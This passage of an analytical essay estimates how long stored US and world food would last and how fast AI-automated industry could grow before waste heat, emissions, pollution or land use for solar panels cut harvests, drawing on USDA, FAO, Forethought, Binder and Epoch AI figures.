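| Stored crops | 709 | 617 |
| Stored meat, dairy and eggs | 32 | 24 |
| Live chickens, pigs and cattle | 165 | 44 |
| Total | 906 | 685 |

The total is about 22 months, and nine-tenths of it is crops. The loss on stored crops is exactly the 13% that people would waste, so Richards appears to make no allowance for grain spoilage.

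Livestock would add little, even though the country has about 1.5 billion chickens, 74 million pigs and 92 million cattle. Workers would have to slaughter and process them all within a short time, and Richards conservatively assumes that they could store only about 30% of the calories. Keeping the animals alive on grain would be worse, because in two and a half months they would eat as many calories of maize as their bodies could provide. Some cattle could survive on grass if the disaster killed only crops.

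Fish now supply about 0.8% of American calories, so a year of fishing at the present rate would feed the country for three days. Richards estimates that the fleet could catch about one more month's worth of food a year, though he considers this uncertain. Extra fishing and sugar from wood together would raise the total to about 26 months.

USDA's figures for 2026 suggest a slightly shorter time. Maize, soybeans, wheat, smaller grains, soybean oil and sugar in store at the start of September come to roughly 630 days of food before waste, compared with Richards's 709. The wheat figure is the June stock plus the new harvest, minus a summer's use. After waste, and with Richards's allowance for animal foods, the total is about 20 months. Stocks could be lower the following September, since *November WASDE* (Tenney 2026) reports a forecast of 1.758 billion bushels of maize left at the end of the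 season, about 10% less than a year earlier. A two-month difference matters because Richards's fastest schedule for a protein plant is 22.4 months.

### Why the date matters so much

If the same disaster struck in December, the stored food would last almost 70 months. Maize and soybeans provide nearly 78% of the calories in American crops, and farmers harvest both in autumn. Wheat stocks peak in September, but wheat provides only about 6% of crop calories. The maize harvest that USDA forecast for 2026, about 407 million tonnes, could feed the country for 5.7 years if none were wasted. A disaster in September would come just before that maize was stored.

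September may be somewhat less dangerous than this suggests. Farmers normally let maize die and dry in the field before they harvest it, so they could still gather much of a ripe crop that died suddenly, unless it was contaminated. In that case, the worst time would be midsummer, before the kernels fill.

The December figure also depends on grain staying edible for nearly six years. Richards expects most of the calories to store well, and dry grain does. But Americans would have to protect it from damp and insects in buildings they normally empty within about a year.

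### How long the world's grain would last

FAO expects world cereal stocks to reach a record 979.9 million tonnes at the close of seasons in 2027, according to *الفاو*, a report from the Syrian state news agency SANA. FAO (2026) puts yearly use at 2,974 million tonnes. USDA's August forecast has almost the same use but far smaller stocks. The table shows how many months each stock forecast would feed 8 billion people at 2,100 kcal per person a day, assuming 3,500 kcal per kilogram of grain.

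| | FAO, December 2026 | USDA, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks at the end of the season (million tonnes) | 979.9 | 772.5 |
| Yearly use (million tonnes) | 2,974 | 2,986 |
| Months at the normal rate of use | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Months if people ate all of it | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Months after 13% waste | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Part of the gap between the agencies comes from the dates of their forecasts, since FAO raised its own by 30 million tonnes between October and December. Most of the rest probably comes from different estimates for China, which does not publish the size of its state reserves.

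Diverting grain to people stretches the world's grain by a factor of 1.7, compared with nearly 6 for American maize. The gain is smaller worldwide because much of the world already eats its grain directly.

Published estimates of how long world stocks would last under rationing are rare and rough. García Martínez et al. and Pearce et al. both give about 6 months, but these estimates are not independent because Denkenberger worked on both papers. Their figure fits the table, which omits oilseeds and vegetable oil. Those would add about a month and a half after waste, bringing the total to 6 to 7.5 months.

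Both agencies add up what each country holds at the end of its own season, just before its new harvest. Those seasons end at different times, so the world should have more than their totals on any given day. But some grain is always in trucks, ships and mills, and people could not use it up without stopping deliveries.

### Who holds the grain

China held 55% of the world's stocks of wheat and coarse grains at the end of the 2024/25 season, and has about 17% of the world's people. According to USDA, it had 128 of the world's 260 million tonnes of wheat and 193 of the 325 million tonnes of coarse grains, which include maize, barley and sorghum. These stocks could have fed China for a year under rationing, not counting its rice.

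Outside China, stored wheat and coarse grains would have fed people for only 2.2 months. Even with all the world's stored rice, they would have had less than 4 months of grain. They would have had only part of that rice, because FAO names China, along with India and Indonesia, among the countries with large rice stocks.

Countries that import most of their wheat usually store little of it. The table shows USDA's August forecast of their wheat stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season, with China for comparison.

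| Country or region | Stocks (million tonnes) | Yearly use (million tonnes) | Months of normal use | Imports as a share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.37 | 5.80 | 0.8 | all |
| Southeast Asia | 3.63 | 31.20 | 1.4 | all |
| Bangladesh | 1.48 | 8.00 | 2.2 | 88% |
| Japan | 1.21 | 6.35 | 2.3 | 87% |
| Middle East (selected countries) | 12.05 | 42.05 | 3.4 | 47% |
| North Africa | 14.10 | 49.13 | 3.4 | 59% |
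| China | 120.20 | 148.00 | 9.7 | 4% |

These figures cover only wheat, which is just part of the diet. Bangladeshis eat far more rice than wheat, and Nigerians get most of their calories from other crops. The figures matter most in North Africa and the Middle East, where bread is the main food. Diverting wheat from animals to people would also help some of these countries very little. Nigeria feeds none of its wheat to animals, whereas Southeast Asia feeds them a third of its wheat and could stretch its stock from 1.4 to 2.1 months.

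### How much food a country needs to bridge the gap

The earlier formula for the store gives a simple rule for a country whose harvests stop completely. Suppose that new food first appears in month a, and that output then rises evenly until it meets the whole need in month b. People live entirely on the store until month a, which uses up a months of food. Between months a and b, new food covers half of the need on average, so the store has to supply the other half. The stock needed, in months of rationed eating, is

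R = a + (b − a)/2 = (a + b)/2

If new food starts in month 12 and output rises evenly to full supply in month 24, the stock needed is 12 + 6 = 18 months' worth of food. If output rose with the square of time, so that most of the growth came late, the stock needed would be 20 months' worth.

The United States would pass this test in September, with 4 months to spare on Richards's count and about 2 on the 2026 figures. The formula also limits how long new food can be delayed, because a and b together can't exceed twice the stock. With 22 months of food, the United States would have a limit of 44, so if new food started in month 12, full supply could come as late as month 32. But if the first protein plants took 22 months, as in Richards's fastest schedule, all the plants would have to open that month at full output.

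A country with 4 months of stored food would be 14 months short, and its stores would run out 8 months before the first new food arrived. To survive on its own, it would need new food to start arriving in month 2, for example, and to meet its whole need by month 6. No published estimate for any resilient food comes close to that. Smaller rations would not solve the problem, because even at half of 2,100 kcal, a starvation ration, the stores would last only 8 months.

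Such a country would have a much better chance if it lost only part of its supply. The stores needed shrink in proportion to the share of food lost, so a country that lost a third would need 6 months of stores instead of 18. With 4 months of stores, it could last until new food arrived only if harvests and imports still covered about 78% of its needs.

### Hoarding, export bans and transport

All these figures assume that a government shares out the food evenly from the first day. Frightened households would hoard it instead. In a country with two months of wheat, families that each bought an extra month's supply would take half the national stock, and poorer families would find little left to buy. Farmers also choose when to sell. Tenney expected American farmers to deliver grain slowly in the last weeks of 2026 because prices had fallen. If they expected a famine to push prices up, they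 would have a stronger reason to wait.

Export bans would widen the differences between countries. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and others restricted rice exports, and the price of traded rice roughly tripled within months although the world's rice harvest had not failed. Richards's account assumes that the United States exports nothing. USDA expects the country to supply about 111 of the 528 million tonnes of grain traded in 2026/27, so halting its exports would remove about a fifth of the grain that importers rely on. The American estimate of 22 months and the world estimate of 6 therefore can't both hold, because giving everyone 6 months would require the United States and China to share most of their stocks.

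Grain can also be in the wrong place. World stocks were at a record in 2026, but they included grain that could not reach the countries that needed it. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) attributes most of that season's rise in stocks to wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine because of disrupted exports. USDA cut its forecast of Russian wheat exports to 39 million tonnes, compared with 48 million the season before, according to *Újabb rossz hírek érkeztek Amerikából* (2026) in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság. Tenney describes Russian attacks on Ukraine's grain ports and on ships. That year, 41 countries needed outside help with food, 31 of them in Africa, according to WAM's *Aggregate cereal production among LIFDCs forecast at 126.5 million tonnes in 2026* (2026).

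## Economic models: how fast automated industry could grow

Stored food would last a fixed number of months. The faster an industry that builds itself could grow, the less warning people would have before they needed that food. Economic models suggest that such an industry could double about once a year if machines could already do all the work. Today's economy would probably take several more years to reach that pace.

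### Three stages of growth

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They call the paper a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. They expect the loop to start after AI has taken over most office work, because physical tasks are harder to automate.

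In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI systems direct them. Workers might wear cameras so that AI systems could advise them, improve how factories run and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become about 2 times as productive and organisations about 3 times, and that about twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken the office jobs. Together these factors multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

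All three factors concern labour, but machines also limit output. A power station that already runs day and night can't generate ten times as much just by having its staff work better. A tenfold gain might be possible on building sites, but the whole economy could not achieve one until it had far more industrial plants.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace human workers. The industry as a whole would copy itself, though no single robot would, and at first it would double in about a year.

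The third stage involves very small machines, because small things are faster to build. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think they may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they take days or weeks as a rough limit on industry's shortest possible doubling time. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, whereas an industry would have to extract and refine its own materials.

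### Two calculations of the first doubling time

Forethought's first calculation estimates how long manufacturing would take to reproduce itself. A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of value a year could reproduce itself in a year. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints "billion" instead of "trillion", evidently by mistake.) At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to reproduce itself. Davidson and Hadshar then guess that AI control would make the process 2–4 times as fast, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

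The two-year figure leaves out compounding, which would shorten it to about 1.4 years because new factories could start building before the old ones had finished copying themselves. On the other hand, it includes only the equipment that manufacturers own. A self-building industry would also have to reproduce the power stations, mines and railways that factories depend on.

The second calculation is about how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months.

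Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate to between one and two years for two reasons. First, the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of its factory, because owners spread that cost over many years. If owners now spread it over ten years and robots began to double every year, this part of the price would grow tenfold. Second, doubling in five months would leave only weeks to build each factory, which would be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the estimate to about a year or less, because AI would remove the need to pay the engineers and managers who now help to make robots. They give this method less weight than the first method.

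The note's main text gives a first doubling time of around a year, but its appendix concludes that it would be "a few years". The longer figure may be safer, because both calculations give about two years, and only guesses about how much AI would raise productivity or cut costs bring that down to one.

### Counting what every industry needs from the others

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) includes the power stations and mines. Damon Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), where Richards worked on his protein schedule. Binder uses the US government's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity aluminium smelters buy. He combines the 2017 tables with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. He then assumes that robots and computers replace all workers,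 and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced.

He sets out the mathematics in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, which he revised in May 2026. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. The matrix A gives the materials and services each industry uses per dollar of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the stock of equipment each industry needs. If nobody consumes or exports anything, all output goes to these uses:

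x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt)

If every industry grows at the same rate g, then dx/dt = gx and the equation becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix. Only one mix of industries with positive output satisfies this equation, and its g is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. It is known as the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

With a single industry, the formula reduces to g = (1 − a − d)/b. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials (a), wears out 5 cents' worth of equipment (d), and requires 75 cents' worth of equipment (b). Then g is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 a year, and output doubles every ln 2/0.6 ≈ 1.2 years. Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries at once. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

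| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, equipment used as now | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Equipment used at emergency levels | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Robots and computers make little difference because Binder expects them to be cheap compared with the work they do. A $30,000 robot that did $260,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in six weeks, and a $425,000 server could do the mental work of more than a hundred people. The server figure depends on how much computing power is needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years with equipment used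 as it is now. Binder concedes that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth a lot, but he expects costs to fall quickly.

In his August article, which seems to be the most recent published estimate, he says that an automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half. He gets similar rates from the tables of other rich countries. His agreement with Forethought is weaker evidence because Davidson and Hadshar credit him with suggesting their first calculation.

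Standard growth models are much less detailed but give similar speeds. *Taking AGI Literally Bananas* (2026) starts with 100 million AI systems, each able to do one person's work, and assumes their number doubles every year. It uses a common formula for output, Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. Once capital has adjusted, output grows as fast as labour, so it also doubles about every year.

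However, if people went on investing about a fifth of output, the capital behind each dollar of yearly output would fall to roughly a tenth of today's level. Factories would have to produce about ten times as much with the same equipment. This is possible in the formula because labour can substitute for machines without limit. In Binder's tables, a tonne of steel always requires the same materials, and a furnace can produce more only by running longer.

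### The delay before fast growth

An economy can double every year only if it already produces mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder calculates how quickly the United States could become such an economy if machines replaced all workers at once and people kept consuming as much as they do now.

Machinery and metal production could double within months, because the country now makes little of either relative to what fast growth would require. Electricity and other utilities would take longest to double, since they are already a large part of the economy and power stations are expensive for the amount they produce. Binder considers utilities the best single measure of the physical economy's size. If new plants opened as soon as investors paid for them and equipment were used at emergency levels, utility output would double in 2.4 years.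 With a six-month construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

The size of the initial investment would affect this delay less than one might expect. Binder illustrates this with a self-building sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share s of national output each year. If k is the equipment needed per dollar of yearly output, the sector matches the rest of the economy after

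t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

years. Because s is inside a logarithm, changing it has a weak effect. If investors diverted 13% of national output, roughly what Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing, the whole economy would double in about five years. If they diverted only 0.1%, it would take about twelve. A government that held investment to a small fraction of its potential would therefore gain years, but growth would eventually reach the same speed.

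Construction delays could be longer than Binder assumes. He bases his estimate on the fastest recent projects, such as Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build. He also counts only half of the construction time, because builders buy materials gradually. The Chongqing protein plant took 21 months to open, a delay of more than 10 months by the same rule, and never reached full output. With a delay of one year, Binder's first doubling would take 5.8 years instead of 4.3. But his tables cover established processes, which should have fewer startup problems than gas fermentation.

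This changeover could begin only once AI systems can do physical work as well as people. Binder writes that no one knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so when the changeover would start is far more uncertain than how fast it would then proceed.

### How fast robot production is growing now

Factories already make robots in large numbers, so the models can be checked against current production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that robot production doubles about every 3 years on average, with large differences between types of robot.

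| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The trend for humanoids is unreliable because it starts from a tiny number, and most customers buy them for research or marketing. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which don't manufacture anything. Robot arms do much of the work in car and electronics factories, but production of them is growing slowest.

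Demand for robots would rise enormously if they could do most manual work. To estimate how production might respond, Denain and Rivière studied sudden surges in the output of goods such as American fighter aircraft in the Second World War and artillery shells after Russia invaded Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Drone output now grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. A similar surge would raise that factor to between 1.8 and 2.8, so output would double every 8 to 14 months.

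Building new factories would delay this response. According to Denain and Rivière, a robot factory would take at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though Western companies could convert car plants in 6 to 10 months.

The supply of parts would be the next limit. A humanoid needs gears called reducers, which turn a motor's speed into the force that moves a limb. The world makes about 3 million reducers of one common type a year, and each humanoid needs six of them, so present output would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times the number made in 2025, so if humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach this limit in about two and a half years.

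Reducer makers could expand, since their work requires less precision than chip-making and no clean rooms. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They assume human managers and workers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots.

Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use around the fourth year. He considers this broadly comparable with Epoch AI's figures after allowing for the delay in opening the first factories. He argues that robots would be a small part of an automated economy's equipment, so making them would limit growth less than producing energy and raw materials would. If so, a shortage of reducers would mainly postpone the start of fast growth.

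### What acceleration would change

These doubling times are for fixed technology. Forethought also considers what would happen if robots became cheaper as factories made more of them. If a robot took half as much effort to make, the stock of robots could grow twice as fast. Historically, costs have halved after about 3 doublings of production for the economy as a whole, 1–10 for chemicals and 2–10 for energy. Computer chips needed only 0.2 doublings, but Davidson and Hadshar treat them as an outlier. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

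Suppose the first doubling takes one year and the doubling time halves after every third doubling. Seven doublings, which multiply industry 128-fold, would then take

3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 = 4.75 years

compared with 7 years at a constant pace. The result depends heavily on how quickly costs fall.

| Doubling time halves after every | Years for 7 doublings, first takes 1 year | Years for 7 doublings, first takes 2 years |
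|---|---|---|
| (never) | 7 | 14 |
| 5th doubling | 6 | 12 |
| 3rd doubling | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| doubling | 2 | 4 |

Learning would make little difference early on unless it were very fast. If the doubling time halved only after every third doubling, industry would still take three years to grow eightfold, the same as without learning. All later doublings would then fit within the next three years, however many there were. Nothing physical can keep growing like that, so the example becomes meaningless when industry runs out of energy, land or ways to shed heat.

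The energy data are another reason to doubt fast learning. Energy costs have sometimes taken as many as 10 doublings to halve, and at that rate seven doublings, the first lasting one year, would take the full seven years. Utilities are the slowest essential industry in Binder's model, so their learning curve may matter more than the one for robots. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slow progress in a single kind of equipment could hold back the rest if engineers found no alternative.

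Adding Binder's changeover gives a longer timeline. If the first two doublings took 4.3 and 2.3 years, and the next five took 20 months each, industry would need about 15 years after full automation to complete all seven. If the doubling time instead halved after the third doubling and again after the sixth, industry would need about 11 years. Assuming one year for each of the seven doublings leaves out this delay and gives about half the 15-year estimate.

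### Objections to fast growth and the replies

Several readers of Binder's series doubted that supply chains could keep up. One thought that makers of advanced chips would struggle to double output every year, because their factories are so complex and their equipment takes so long to arrive. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could make up for long waits by expanding chip production more. He added that he had not investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. The reducer limit is an example, since a table that groups gears with other machinery would not show it. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* similarly wrote that tooling and supply chains have always held manufacturers back more than design has.

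Binder calculates that depletion of metal ores would reduce the growth rate by only 0.02 a year, because mining is only about 1% of output. As companies use up the best deposits, they have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Copper worries Binder most. He estimates that the equipment needed to mine a tonne of it would double if the economy grew fivefold and more than triple if it grew tenfold. Below about 0.1% copper, the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in most electrical equipment before ores become that poor.

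Oil is scarcer, and making the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the recoverable supply. Binder estimates that if people also stopped burning coal and gas to protect the climate, the doubling time would be nearer two years than one at today's production costs.

Solar power might also limit how fast automated industry could grow. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one objection was that a solar panel takes about a year to repay the investment in making it. If that means energy, solar power could double in about 8 months if all of the panels' output went into making more panels, or in about 17 months if half did. These rates are close to those in the economic models, which leaves little room for acceleration without better panels. One reader replied that the one-year figure applies to current technology, and pointed out that some plants,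 such as duckweed, can double in a day or two.

Some tasks might resist automation, but Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold (a little more than four doublings) before it ran short of labour. This assumes those workers could learn the remaining task, which might be difficult if it required skill.

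Another reader asked who would buy so many goods. People might not want twice as many every year, so demand could limit growth as long as people controlled the economy. Others replied that automated factories do not need human customers, and that rival countries could keep building for an arms race. Growth of this kind is the most likely to harm farming, because nobody would have a reason to stop it when people had enough.

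Governments could also forbid the expansion. Binder argues that a ban would be hard to maintain because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and a country that allowed it would soon be much richer than those that refused. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about this work in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and Forethought summarises his result as doubling roughly every year even under heavy regulation. But slow permits and local bans could delay the start by years, which would help food planners even if a permanent ban were impossible.

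A contributor who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that fast growth is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. Binder partly accepts this limit. He notes that most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth, and argues that they are implicitly predicting machines will not take over all work. He says they may be right, and writes that current AI systems are not close to doing everything people can do.

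## Physical calculations: when industrial growth would cut harvests

If an automated economy doubled about once a year, as Forethought and Binder estimate, the time before harvests fell would depend on how many times industry could double before seriously damaging farming. It could do this by taking farmland for solar panels and factories, releasing enough heat to warm the climate, emitting greenhouse gases and poisons, or using up the gas, fertiliser, water and electricity that farmers need.

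For each channel, the number of doublings is

n = log₂(harmful scale ÷ present scale)

An industry that becomes harmful at 8 times its present size has 3 doublings left, and one that becomes harmful at 1,000 times has about 10. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the harmful size and the present size, so a tenfold error in either changes the answer by only 3.3 doublings. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses the same property to find that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1% a year makes its planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, almost regardless of its starting point.

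The number of doublings before industrial growth harms farming depends on how much energy the growing industry uses now. The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of 19 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), and a world economy that automated itself would start at that level. A separate machine industry that used 1% as much energy would need another 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100) to do the same harm.

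### How much heat the planet can shed

Nearly all the energy people use to melt steel, run computers or do anything else ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space, as the physics blog Do the Math explains. Heat from fuel or nuclear reactions therefore adds to the heat from the sun, and the surface warms until it radiates the extra amount.

The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so one watt per square metre over the whole planet is 510 TW. Today's global energy use of 19 TW comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre, which matches Balbi and Lingam's figure. Greenhouse gases from human activity add about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

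Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add about 4 watts of heating per square metre. To match that with waste heat, industry would have to use about 2,040 TW, or 107 times today's energy use. Reaching that level would take 6.7 doublings from today's use, or 13.4 doublings starting from 1% of today's use.

Balbi and Lingam calculate the resulting warming as

ΔT = T₀ [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

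where T₀ is the present average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the incoming sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the 30% of it that the planet reflects. For 4 watts per square metre, this gives 1.2°C. Climate models give about 3°C for doubled carbon dioxide, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces. The formula leaves out these feedbacks, so it probably underestimates the warming. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on a projection for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C, compared with 0.44–0.54°C in a full climate simulation.

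The table gives the number of doublings from today's energy use with the formula, and with feedbacks as strong as those for carbon dioxide.

| Warming | Heat needed, formula (W/m²) | Doublings | Heat needed, with feedbacks (W/m²) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 10 | 8.1 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 6°C | 20 | 9.1 | 8 | 7.7 |
| 12°C | 42 | 10.1 | 16 | 8.7 |

Balbi and Lingam use 6°C as a threshold because some ecological models predict a worldwide collapse of biodiversity after rapid warming of that size. The 12°C threshold comes from earlier research, which proposed that heat stress at that level could make large regions uninhabitable for most mammals, including people. Balbi and Lingam think that limit may be too high, because it leaves out how species depend on one another. Their own upper threshold is about 42°C of warming, at which the planet could lose much of its liquid water. Harvests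 would fall sooner. Without adaptation, each degree of warming lowers world yields by very roughly 3% for rice and soya and 6–7% for wheat and maize, so 3°C would cut the staple harvest by about 10–20%, a serious loss that would not end farming. The next doubling, to 6°C, would probably do much more harm, because maize yields drop steeply above about 30°C. Waste heat would also be worse for crops than the same warming from carbon dioxide, which helps many plants grow.

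Some regions would warm well before the planet as a whole. Flanner (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, calculated waste heat of 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe, compared with 0.028 worldwide. In his scenario for 2100, parts of the continents warm by 0.4–0.9°C, although his slides on this work put average waste heat worldwide that year at only 0.19 watts per square metre. That corresponds to about five times today's energy use, or 2.3 doublings. Waste heat over a small area has less effect, because wind carries it away. The slides give 4.2 watts per square metre for the Netherlands in 2005, as much as doubled carbon dioxide would add, yet Dutch farms remain among the most productive in the world.

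### What other estimates of the heat limit assume

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that the Earth's limited capacity to absorb heat will be the main constraint on AI in the coming decades. They don't calculate the limit, but in their illustration industry crosses it when AI systems manage ten times as much production as people do now. If energy use also rose tenfold, waste heat would reach about 0.4 watts per square metre, a seventh of what greenhouse gases already add. Zhu and Zhu expect an abrupt ecological shift that a linear estimate would miss. Such a shift is possible, but at that scale greenhouse gases would be the more likely cause.

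In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, who researches the economics of advanced AI, estimates that the Earth could sustain about a million watts per person. For 8 billion people, that is 8,000 TW, or about 16 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If the energy came from nuclear power, the formula would give nearly 5°C of warming, and feedbacks could bring it to 12°C. Shulman has sunlight in mind, which would heat the planet less, but 8,000 TW is more than the solar panels described below could collect from all the world's land.

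Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, estimates that growth would reach a thermodynamic limit in less than 400 years at ordinary rates, or about 26 years after the invention of superintelligence. At his ordinary rate of one doubling about every 35 years, the economy could double at most 11 times in 400 years. If it doubled the same number of times in 26 years, each doubling would take about 2.3 years, which is slower than Binder's main estimate.

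### How long the oceans would delay the warming

Seawater warms slowly, so temperatures would lag behind the growth of industry. Anderson, Knight and colleagues (2010), in *Climate forcings and climate sensitivities diagnosed from atmospheric global circulation models*, treat the heat that oceans absorb as a temporary reduction in the warming push. A simple model gives a rough idea of the delay. Let C be the heat needed to warm the top 70 metres of the ocean by one degree, averaged over the Earth, and λ the extra heat the planet radiates for each degree of warming. Then

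C dT/dt = Q − λT

If the waste heat Q grows at a steady rate g, the warming settles into

T = Q/(λ + Cg)

While waste heat Q grows exponentially at rate g per year, warming is about Q/(λ + Cg), where λ is the extra heat the Earth radiates to space per degree of warming and C is the ocean's effective heat capacity. Without the ocean, warming would be Q/λ. If 4 watts per square metre eventually causes 3°C, λ is about 1.3 watts per square metre per degree, and C is about 6.4 watt-years per square metre per degree. If industry doubled every year, g would be 0.69, and the world would have warmed by 0.7°C when waste heat reached 4 watts per square metre. Warming would reach 3°C after another 2.1 doublings, or about two years later. With a doubling every 20 months, the delay would be about two and a half years.

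The delay would be shorter for crops, because land warms faster than the sea. It would also mean that early warming understated the warming to come. If industry stopped growing at 4 watts per square metre but kept running, the world would still eventually warm by 3°C, with most of the remaining warming arriving within about five years. Unlike the heating from carbon dioxide, waste heat stops as soon as the machines do.

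### Emissions and poisons

An industry that burned fossil fuels would warm the planet sooner. According to *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* (Zhang and Caldeira, 2015), the carbon dioxide from burning a fuel traps more heat within two months than the fire released. A power plant takes longer to reach that point because it keeps adding heat as its carbon dioxide builds up. Climate Central (2015) gives 95 days for a coal plant, 124 for oil and 161 for gas.

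Because carbon dioxide accumulates, the number of doublings needed to add 4 watts per square metre of heating depends on how fast industry grows. An industry that doubles every year has burned, in total, about 1.4 years' worth of fuel at its current rate. If it started from today's energy use and ran entirely on fossil fuels, after 5.4 doublings it would have emitted about 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with the 41 billion tonnes people now emit in a year. If four-fifths of that stayed in the air over those few years, it would add about 2.5 watts per square metre, and waste heat would add another 1.6, bringing the total to about 4. Waste heat alone would take 6.7 doublings to reach that level. If industry doubled every two years, the gas would have more time to build up, and 4.7 doublings would be enough.

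Fuel supply would be less of a constraint than one might expect. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* lists reserves of about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, enough to produce 3,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It finds that an automated economy could grow by up to 115% a year with today's energy sources but only 48% a year on current solar panels, doubling every 7 and 17 months respectively. Prioritizing speed would therefore be a reason to burn fossil fuels.

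Harm from pollution is much harder to express as a number of industrial doublings. Ground-level ozone, which forms from exhaust gases in sunlight, enters leaves and slows their growth. It already reduces the world's wheat and soya harvests by several percent. Critch and Tsimerman don't say how much industry it would take to cause the pollution in their story, and there seems to be no published estimate. With filters, industry can grow with almost no added pollution. China, for example, cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by more than two-thirds in little over a decade while its economy kept growing. The damage therefore depends on whether anyone makes the machines use filters.

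Solar power can also pollute soil. Binder describes a cheap plastic panel that contains lead and lasts one year. A fleet producing 1,000 TW would need 61 million tonnes of lead, or about 2.4 grams per square metre of panel. If owners left the old panels to rot, they would add about 9 milligrams of lead to each kilogram of topsoil every year. European limits for farm soil range from 50 to 300 milligrams per kilogram, so after a decade or two the land might be unfit to return to farming. Recycling would prevent this, and at that scale lead would be scarce enough to be worth recovering.

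### How many panels would fit on farmland

Solar panels collect far more energy from land than crops do. Binder assumes that sunlight at a sunny site averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Panels that convert 25% of this, then lose a fifth of their output to dust, heat and wiring, deliver 40 watts. A good maize field stores about half a watt per square metre in its grain. An industry that needed electricity could therefore outbid most farmers for the same field, unless the price of food rose enormously.

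The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, so the calculation is short:

| Land under panels | Area (million km²) | Power (TW) | Doublings from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of cropland | 1.6 | 64 | 1.8 |
| 45% of cropland | 7.2 | 290 | 3.9 |
| All cropland | 16 | 640 | 5.1 |
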